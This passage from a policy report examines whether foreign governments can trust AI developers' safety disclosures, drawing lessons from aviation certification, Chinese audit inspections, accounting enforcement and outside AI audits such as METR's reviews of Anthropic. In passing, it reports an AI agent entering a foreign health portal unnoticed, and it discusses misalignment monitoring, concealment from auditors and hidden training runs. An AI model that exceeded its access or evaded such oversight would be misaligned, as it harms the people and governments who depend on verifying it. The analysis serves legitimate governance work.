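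It's harder to know whether a rival would believe that American courts are independent. A 2021 report by China's foreign ministry describes American democracy as a game of money politics, which would imply that rich companies needn't fear prosecutors, but the officials who wrote it may not believe it. Chinese companies have acted as if American judges sometimes rule against the Pentagon. Xiaomi, a phone maker, sued in 2021 over its inclusion on a list of Chinese military companies, and the Pentagon dropped the listing after a judge blocked it. Hesai, which makes laser sensors, lost a similar case in 2025. These cases are better evidence than the report, but they concern whether American courts will protect a Chinese company, not whether they will punish an American one for misleading China.

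A visible case against a leading developer should change a rival's mind more than an ally's. Imagine that a state that enforces its law honestly sues after 60% of serious incidents, while a state that protects its industry sues after only 10%, for show. One lawsuit then makes honest enforcement six times as likely relative to protection. With the same publication rates as before, the two officials would update like this:

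| | Chance of honest enforcement, before and after the suit | Confidence in the developer's reassurance, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 90%, then 98% | 72%, then 75% |
| Rival | 10%, then 40% | 52%, then 58% |

The rival changes its view more but remains much less confident. To become more confident, it would need to see several expensive penalties, ideally in cases the home government would have preferred to keep quiet. A rival that thinks the lawsuits are staged won't change its view at all, even if the home state improves its institutions.

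A rival government that distrusts the developer's home state needs evidence that doesn't depend on that state, such as its own tests of a released model or a warning it can check on its own servers. Another country's regulator can help if the rival trusts it more than it trusts the home state. For American developers, the European Commission comes closest to this role, although a Chinese official may see the EU as too close to Washington.

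## Lessons from aviation, auditing and accounting

Aviation regulators accept foreign aircraft largely because the manufacturer's home regulator has approved them, and American investors buy shares in companies whose accounts Chinese firms have audited. Both groups have had to decide how far to rely on information that another state requires, and both have at some point refused to rely on it. They have more years of experience with this than anyone has with AI disclosures, and researchers have measured some of that experience.

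### How countries accept each other's aircraft

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of airliner, it has to show its home regulator that the design is safe by submitting analyses, test results and descriptions of each system. If the regulator is satisfied, it issues a type certificate. Most importing countries validate that certificate instead of repeating all the work. Under an agreement that took effect in 2011, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concentrates on unusual features of American designs and on points where the two sets of rules differ. It accepts the findings of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on most other matters, and the FAA does the same for European designs.

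The FAA authorises Boeing employees to approve much of Boeing's work on the agency's behalf, so a European regulator who accepted an FAA finding might have been relying on the judgement of a Boeing employee.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane had software called MCAS that could automatically push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know this. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials, and agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million criminal fine. Because of the deception, the plane's pilot manuals didn't mention MCAS, so airlines and regulators around the world were missing the same information as the FAA.

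In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the public learned of the estimate only a year later, at a congressional hearing.

### When foreign regulators stopped relying on the FAA

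| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 people |
| 11 March 2019 | China grounds the plane, and the FAA tells other regulators that it is still airworthy |
| 12 March 2019 | Britain, the EU and others ground it |
| 13 March 2019 | Canada grounds it, followed hours later by the United States |
| November 2020 | The FAA lets it fly again |
| January 2021 | EASA does so too |
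| January 2023 | Chinese airlines resume passenger flights with it |

China's regulator grounded the MAX, pointing out that two new planes of that model had crashed soon after take-off. It didn't know what had caused the second crash, and it didn't accuse the FAA of hiding anything. Suppose, in round numbers, that a safe modern airliner has one fatal crash in five million flights, and that the MAX had made half a million. If the MAX were equally safe, the chance of two or more fatal crashes would be about 0.5%. Anyone who read the news could do this calculation without seeing Boeing's filings.

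Foreign regulators didn't take the FAA's word when it came to ending the grounding either. EASA set four conditions:

1. EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes itself, without delegating the work to the FAA.
2. It had to complete a broader review of the design, independent of the FAA's.
3. The causes of both accidents had to be well enough understood.
4. Pilots had to have adequate training.

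EASA's specialists spent over a year and a half on the review and flew the modified plane themselves. They accepted nearly the same changes as the FAA, with a few differences, such as letting pilots switch off a false stall warning. The review mostly confirmed the FAA's work, but European passengers had more reason to believe the result because a second regulator had reached it.

The FAA also opened its certification of the 737 MAX to a panel with regulators from nine other jurisdictions, including China, Indonesia and the EU. In October 2019 the panel concluded that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to judge it properly. EASA resumed cooperation with the FAA but said it would examine American designs more closely. China took almost two years longer than Europe to resume flights. It was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the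 delay was due to safety concerns.

AI officials can't count on such clear evidence. A plane crash is impossible to hide, and under international rules the country where it happens leads the investigation. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France, not to the United States. But when an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, nobody noticed for weeks, and the developer held the records of what the agent had done. A country also can't stop an agent that runs on a computer in San Francisco the way it can bar a suspect plane from its airspace.

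EASA could insist on its own review of the 737 MAX because Boeing needed to sell planes in Europe. The EU's AI Office has similar leverage over models on the European market, so the MAX case supports giving it direct access to those models rather than having it rely on a developer's home regulator. The case is less relevant to military rivals, because a government may well want to hide what its AI can do, while no government benefits from hidden faults in another country's airliners.

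### American inspectors and Chinese audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American audit regulator, inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States, wherever those firms are. Its inspectors read the audit's working papers, which record what the auditors checked, to see whether the auditors had enough evidence for their conclusions. For over a decade China refused access to these papers, citing state secrets and its sovereignty. American investors could read a Chinese company's accounts and the auditor's opinion on them, but the PCAOB couldn't check the work behind that opinion.

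In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had fabricated sales, which it later put at about $300 million. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. According to a notice from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), reproduced by Justia (2021), the Act requires the board to determine whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting or investigating auditors. If the obstruction lasted three consecutive years, shares of companies using those auditors could no longer trade in the United States. Congress later cut the period to two years.

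The PCAOB ruled against mainland China and Hong Kong in 2021, and the US and Chinese governments reached an agreement in August 2022. TMTPost reports that the board chose which two firms to inspect without consulting the Chinese government, saw complete working papers and could question everyone involved in the audits. The board withdrew its rulings that December, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms*. Rappler (2023) reports that the agreement saved roughly 200 companies from possible delisting.

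The PCAOB's inspectors examined eight audits, including some of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. They found serious deficiencies in seven (88%): all four by KPMG Huazhen, in mainland China, and three of the four by PwC in Hong Kong. The rate for all the audits the PCAOB inspected that year was about 40%. Such a deficiency means that the auditor gathered too little evidence; the accounts may still be accurate. The sample was also small, and the PCAOB said that it often finds similar problems on first inspections in other countries. Still, investors who, before the inspections, had assumed that these audits were as good as others would have been too optimistic.

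Access then led to penalties. In November 2023 the board fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. In July 2025 it permanently barred a Hong Kong firm over its work for Luckin and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

The arrangement has survived into 2026, but the American side has less confidence in it. In February the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance on audit deal*, 2026). In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, made his first visit to China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior regulators in Beijing (China Economic Review,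 *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). The American side repeated that it doesn't lower its standards in China and that cooperation depends on continued full access (Caixin, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*, 2026).

Some critics worry more about the inspectors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB may be under pressure to overlook problems at the largest audit firms. Its enforcement has slowed. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* reports 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the board changed leaders in July and five afterwards, a drop from about four a month to one. These figures cover auditors everywhere, not just in China. A government that wins access to another country's records also has to make sure its own inspectors remain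 willing to use that access.

The 2020 law worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money and stood to lose it on a fixed schedule. The government of a large market could similarly threaten to bar AI developers' models unless its inspectors can see the safety records. But the companies with the most to hide may prefer to leave. Two weeks before the 2022 agreement, five large state-owned Chinese companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would delist from New York. An AI developer that works mainly for its country's armed forces would probably find a foreign market even easier to give up.

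Records of how a developer guards its model weights would also be riskier to hand over than audit papers.

### Accounting rules with and without stronger enforcement

From 2005 many countries required listed companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules. Early studies found that shares became easier to trade afterwards, especially in the EU, and many people credited the new rules. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) tested whether the improvement came instead from stronger enforcement, which some countries had introduced at the same time.

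Accounting researchers have measured liquidity, which is roughly how cheaply investors can buy and sell a share. One indicator is the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share. Traders widen this gap when they fear that the other side knows something they don't, so a narrower gap suggests that they trust the available information more. Foreign governments' trust in AI disclosures has no equivalent measure.

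The sample contained 613,752 quarterly observations of companies in 56 countries from 2001 to 2009. Christensen and colleagues asked regulators, accountants and academics when each country had substantially changed its enforcement, for example by setting up a new agency or starting to review companies' accounts without waiting for a complaint. Companies end their financial years in different months, so their first reports under the new rules came out in different quarters. This helped separate the effect of the rules from other changes in the markets.

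| Group | Change in liquidity |
|---|---|
| Five European countries that adopted IFRS and strengthened enforcement together (Britain, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway) | Up 18% to 23% |
| Other EU countries that adopted IFRS | No significant change |
| Countries outside the EU that adopted IFRS | No significant change |
| Japan, which strengthened enforcement without adopting IFRS | Significant increase |

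In the five countries, the average company's investors saved between $350,000 and $1.5 million a year in trading costs. Countries with strong legal systems that adopted the rules without changing enforcement mostly showed no significant gain, so a new disclosure rule may add nothing even where the conditions for trustworthy enforcement exist.

Some companies had already been using International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) voluntarily, so the mandate barely changed their accounts. Their shares became more liquid too, but only in countries that strengthened enforcement. Investors seem to have trusted much the same kind of report more once a regulator was checking it. This result is the closest parallel to the choice between voluntary and mandated AI disclosure.

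The study can't prove that enforcement caused the improvement. Governments that strengthened enforcement may also have made other useful changes, and deciding which changes were "substantive" took some judgement. In the five countries, the rules and the enforcement arrived together, so nobody can fully separate their effects. Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, interpret the same evidence as showing that both contributed. The question was still open when Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024) returned to it in *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*. The firmest conclusion is that new rules alone achieved little.

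The finding that IFRS changed little without enforcement may not carry over to AI. Every country in the study already had accounting rules, some very similar to IFRS, so the mandate only replaced one set of required reports with another. SB 53 requires safety frameworks and incident reports that no earlier Californian law required, and a first mandate could achieve more than a revised one, even with weak enforcement. But IFRS may have changed so little without enforcement because it leaves managers a lot of discretion, and SB 53 gives developers at least as much.

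Investors who distrust a company's accounts can sell its shares, and the company can see their opinion in the share price. A government that distrusts a rival's AI developer has no similar way out, because it still faces whatever danger the developer creates. If it misjudges the developer, it could lose far more than an investor would lose on a share.

### Whether companies can borrow another country's law

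A company from a country with weak courts can try to gain credibility by subjecting itself to a stricter country's laws. When a Mexican company lists its shares in New York, it comes under SEC oversight and American investors can sue it, which should give investors more reason to trust it. Scholars call this bonding. Between 1990 and 2001, foreign companies listed on major American exchanges were worth 17.5% more on average than those that were not, according to figures collected by Shnitser (2010). The premium was larger for companies from countries that protected investors poorly.

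Siegel (2005), in *Can foreign firms bond themselves effectively by renting US securities laws?*, found that neither the SEC nor small shareholders had effectively enforced US securities law against foreign companies with American listings, and that some Mexican insiders exploited this with impunity. From the start of 1995 to mid-2002, the SEC took legal action against only 13 such companies. None was from Mexico, South Korea, Brazil or Russia, although newspapers and local prosecutors had documented wrongdoing at numerous Mexican companies.

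Shnitser objects that this count needs a comparison with American companies. Siegel searched the SEC's announcements and interviewed 116 lawyers, but he didn't start from a full list of foreign companies. A rough comparison makes his figure look less extreme. His thirteen cases in seven and a half years come to about 1.7 a year. Between 1,000 and 1,350 foreign companies were registered with the SEC each year from 2000 to 2008, which suggests an annual rate of about 0.15%. A study Shnitser cites put the annual rate of financial misrepresentation cases at 0.32% of all listed companies. The periods and definitions differ, but on these figures foreign companies faced perhaps half the already small risk for listed companies as a whole.

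Regulators have ordinary reasons to neglect foreign cases. The evidence is abroad and expensive to get, and many of the victims may live elsewhere. An American prosecutor deciding whether to pursue an AI developer for misleading Kenya would have the evidence close at hand, but the victims would still be foreigners.

Siegel's alternative explanation is that companies can build a reputation even when the law is weak, because a listing brings closer scrutiny from analysts. A 2010 US Supreme Court ruling made it possible to test this. Under *Morrison v. National Australia Bank*, people who bought a foreign company's shares outside the United States could no longer join American class actions for fraud. If investors valued those lawsuits as a guarantee of honesty, share prices should have fallen. *What Makes the Bonding Stick?* (Licht, Poliquin and colleagues, 2017), which Siegel co-wrote, found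 that prices rose or didn't change significantly when the court's view became clear, and found no sign that companies' disclosures got worse afterwards.

This is evidence against the idea that the threat of lawsuits makes foreign companies credible, but it covers only part of the law, because the SEC kept its powers and people who bought shares in the United States could still sue. Investors may also have thought class actions cost companies more than they were worth.

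A Chinese AI developer that wanted Brazil's trust could put its models on the European market and submit to the AI Act. Siegel's findings suggest that Brazilian officials should ask how often the European Commission has punished a foreign developer for a false report, not just whether it has the power to. So far the Commission has announced no such penalty. Reputation may not substitute for enforcement as well as it did for Mexican companies, whose accounts analysts could study year after year, because hardly anyone outside an AI developer can observe its internal models.

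Enforcement also depends on where a company's people and property are. Fried and Kamar argue that hundreds of Chinese companies listed in the United States, including Alibaba, have controlling insiders who are largely "law-proof" because they, their records and their assets are in China. The European Commission would have the same trouble collecting a fine from a developer based entirely in China. It could still restrict the developer's models in Europe, but that would matter little to a company with few European customers. The threat of enforcement is stronger for Anthropic's prospectus, because American courts can reach the company's executives and most of its assets.

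## What outside auditors add

A foreign government that can't inspect a developer's records may be able to rely on an outside auditor who has inspected them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside assessors examine non-public information and publish their conclusions. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require audits of large developers.

### What an auditor can check

If a system card reports that a model failed 90% of a set of hacking tasks, readers have to take the figure on trust. An auditor can rerun some of the tasks and check that the company tested the same version that customers use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that auditors read release checklists and interview staff in several departments to find out whether a company follows its own framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project had only OpenAI's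 published text as evidence. An auditor could have asked OpenAI's staff how they had understood the cybersecurity rule before anyone complained.

Auditors can also see whether a company left out something that would change a reader's mind. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic put AI's acceleration of its research at less than a factor of 2, but METR could also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. The public figure may well have been accurate, but it did not show how close the estimate was to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

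### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much an audit rules out.

| Level | Length | What it should catch | What it can miss | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
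| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Careless practice; cherry-picked test results | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

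*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-1, auditors largely trust what the company tells them about anything they can't test. A clean AAL-1 result should therefore reassure a government that thinks a developer is honest but possibly careless much more than one that suspects it of lying.

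Rival governments would need far more assurance. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party wouldn't rely even on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high. They designed AAL-4 partly for uses such as verifying cooperation between the US and China, and call its results "treaty-grade". When they gave dates for the top two levels, they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

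Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would get more work if governments adopted it. They are also among the few people who have assessed frontier developers from the inside, so their doubts about the lower levels deserve more weight than their enthusiasm for auditing in general.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, reviewed Anthropic's reports repeatedly in 2026. In March, after reading an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with parts of it. Anthropic sent METR a revised version, and METR expected the public version to follow it.

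In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what the reviewers had seen, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again expected changes to the public report. Foreign readers benefit from such corrections even if they never read METR's review.

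The October review covered the risk that Anthropic's models might pursue goals their developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

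METR's largest study of Anthropic came out in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Benchmark scores alone gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method, so METR presumably relied a good deal on the other evidence.

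METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

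A foreign official therefore knows roughly what is missing but can't redo METR's reasoning. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another honest expert with the same documents might have settled on a different figure. An official who accepts METR's estimate is trusting its judgement as well as its honesty. A Chinese official has an additional problem, since Chinese developers are presumably among those that Anthropic least wants to help.

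The August report let METR compare public evidence with private evidence on two subjects, acceleration and monitoring, and the public evidence was more reassuring on both. Two comparisons at one company don't establish a general rule, but officials would be sensible to suspect that an unaudited report presents a developer favourably.

### Access and publication rights

METR did the October review under much weaker terms than it has now. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

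Anthropic now gives a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

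OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. If an assessor found that an agent had entered a foreign health system, a month's delay could do harm unless OpenAI warned the country privately.

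Officials also need to know whether a company can leave an assessment without anyone noticing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study's terms let a company drop out silently, and the published report sometimes leaves out unflattering claims. If six companies joined a similar study and the two with the worst results quietly left, readers would see four fairly good results and not know that two were missing. Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's pilot, but a foreign reader couldn't have ruled it out from the list of participants.

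### Voluntary and mandated audits

| Arrangement | Does a law require it? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No | Under way |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No | Agreements announced in November |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No | Companies have until 31 December to hire auditors |
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | They set up a framework for AI audits | Signed by the governor |
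| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits starting in 2028 |

The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that missed the deadline would not break the law. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline, so the auditors may start work before they know what to measure the companies against. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to partner with "auditors or evaluators", which its existing arrangement with METR might already satisfy.

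WilmerHale describes California's AB 1405 and SB 813 as creating a state-recognised auditing framework that includes independent verification organisations, and counts California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia. The governor's office calls the new rules the first US standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The two laws seem to deal mainly with how audits work and who carries them out. SB 53 still doesn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor, but SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to obtain independent child-safety audits.

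Illinois's law comes closest to solving the problem of silent withdrawal, because a developer can't lawfully skip its audit after a bad year. A missing audit would be evidence of a violation, whereas a missing voluntary review might only mean the developer and reviewer couldn't agree on terms.

An annual audit may be too slow, though. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and the software around them. They propose that auditors list the conditions under which each finding stays valid, and withdraw the finding when those conditions no longer hold. In autumn 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. Fifteen days earlier, it had given no warning that it was about to do so. An official relying on an audit from the previous January would have missed the change.

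### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, India, where factories traditionally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Auditors under the old system routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Those under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

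AI developers currently choose their own assessors. METR is in a better position than the Gujarat auditors in one respect, because it took no payment from Anthropic for the November study. It did accept free tokens (the units in which companies sell use of their models), which it mostly used for data analysis. Brundage and colleagues would forbid audited companies from paying their auditors at AAL-3 and above, and they propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms.

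Auditors can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

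METR's record makes the first objection less worrying. Seven weeks after Gyges wrote, while Anthropic was selling shares to the public, METR reported that the company had understated its acceleration. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have published that. The report doesn't show what METR may have chosen not to pursue.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisors, but Anthropic could end METR's access. Doing so would bring bad publicity, which gives METR some protection while people are paying attention. A law could protect auditors more by letting a regulator appoint them and requiring the regulator's consent to dismiss them.

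### Auditors from the developer's own country

A competent auditor can partly make up for weak enforcement. Under the unenforced mandate described earlier, 95% of careful developers and 95% of careless ones publish the same reassurance. If an auditor exposes 60% of the careless developers that publish it and never wrongly accuses a careful one, then out of 100 developers of each kind, 95 careful ones and 38 careless ones keep an unchallenged reassurance. Officials who trust the auditor should therefore be 71% confident that a developer with an unchallenged reassurance is careful, instead of 50%.

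A rival might think there is only a 10% chance that an American auditor would expose an American company. Its confidence should then be about 52%, barely more than without an audit. If a second auditor that the rival trusts independently checked the same developers and was just as good at exposing careless ones, its confidence would rise to 73%. (All these rates are invented.)

Allies seem to consider METR competent, since it is partnering with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office. But the European Commission checks experts for recent ties to a developer before appointing them to evaluate that developer's models, and a team that had just spent months inside Anthropic might not pass. Chinese officials' view of METR is not publicly known.

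Even an honest American auditor such as METR has to obey American law. The US government showed in June 2026 that it was willing to deny foreigners access to Anthropic's most capable models. If the government classified an audit finding, METR couldn't lawfully share it with Brazil and might not be allowed to reveal that it existed.

### Joint audits and technical verification

An audit team from several countries would be harder for one government to silence. Brundage and colleagues expect that AAL-4 audit teams may need security clearances and members from more than one jurisdiction. These requirements are hard to meet together, because the US is unlikely to clear a Chinese inspector to see an American developer's secrets.

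Both sides might more readily accept an auditor from a country they both trust, but no organisation is publicly known to have deep access to both American and Chinese frontier developers. The British and American institutes have tested models together, which is more limited than an audit because testing a model doesn't show whether the company followed its own rules.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests are especially useful to foreign governments, which can check part of an audit if the auditor publishes a test that anyone can run on a released model. These governments still can't check the auditor's account of internal models or security.

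Technical verification would reduce the need to trust any auditor. At AAL-4, a developer's chips would produce cryptographic records of their work, and inspectors would compare these with the computing power the developer owns. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and the records account for 92% of their working time. Inspectors could then ask how the remaining 8%, equivalent to 8,000 chips, was used. Brundage and colleagues would add unannounced inspections, separately chosen audit teams and rewards for employees who report hidden computing.

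None of this is ready for governments to rely on. Even if it were, such records could show that a company hadn't secretly trained a model above an agreed size, but not that the company had correctly judged the danger of a model it had declared.

Inspections also risk exposing the information that protects model weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it for the auditors. A government that distrusted the developer would need a way to check those summaries, especially if the developer had built the AI that wrote them.
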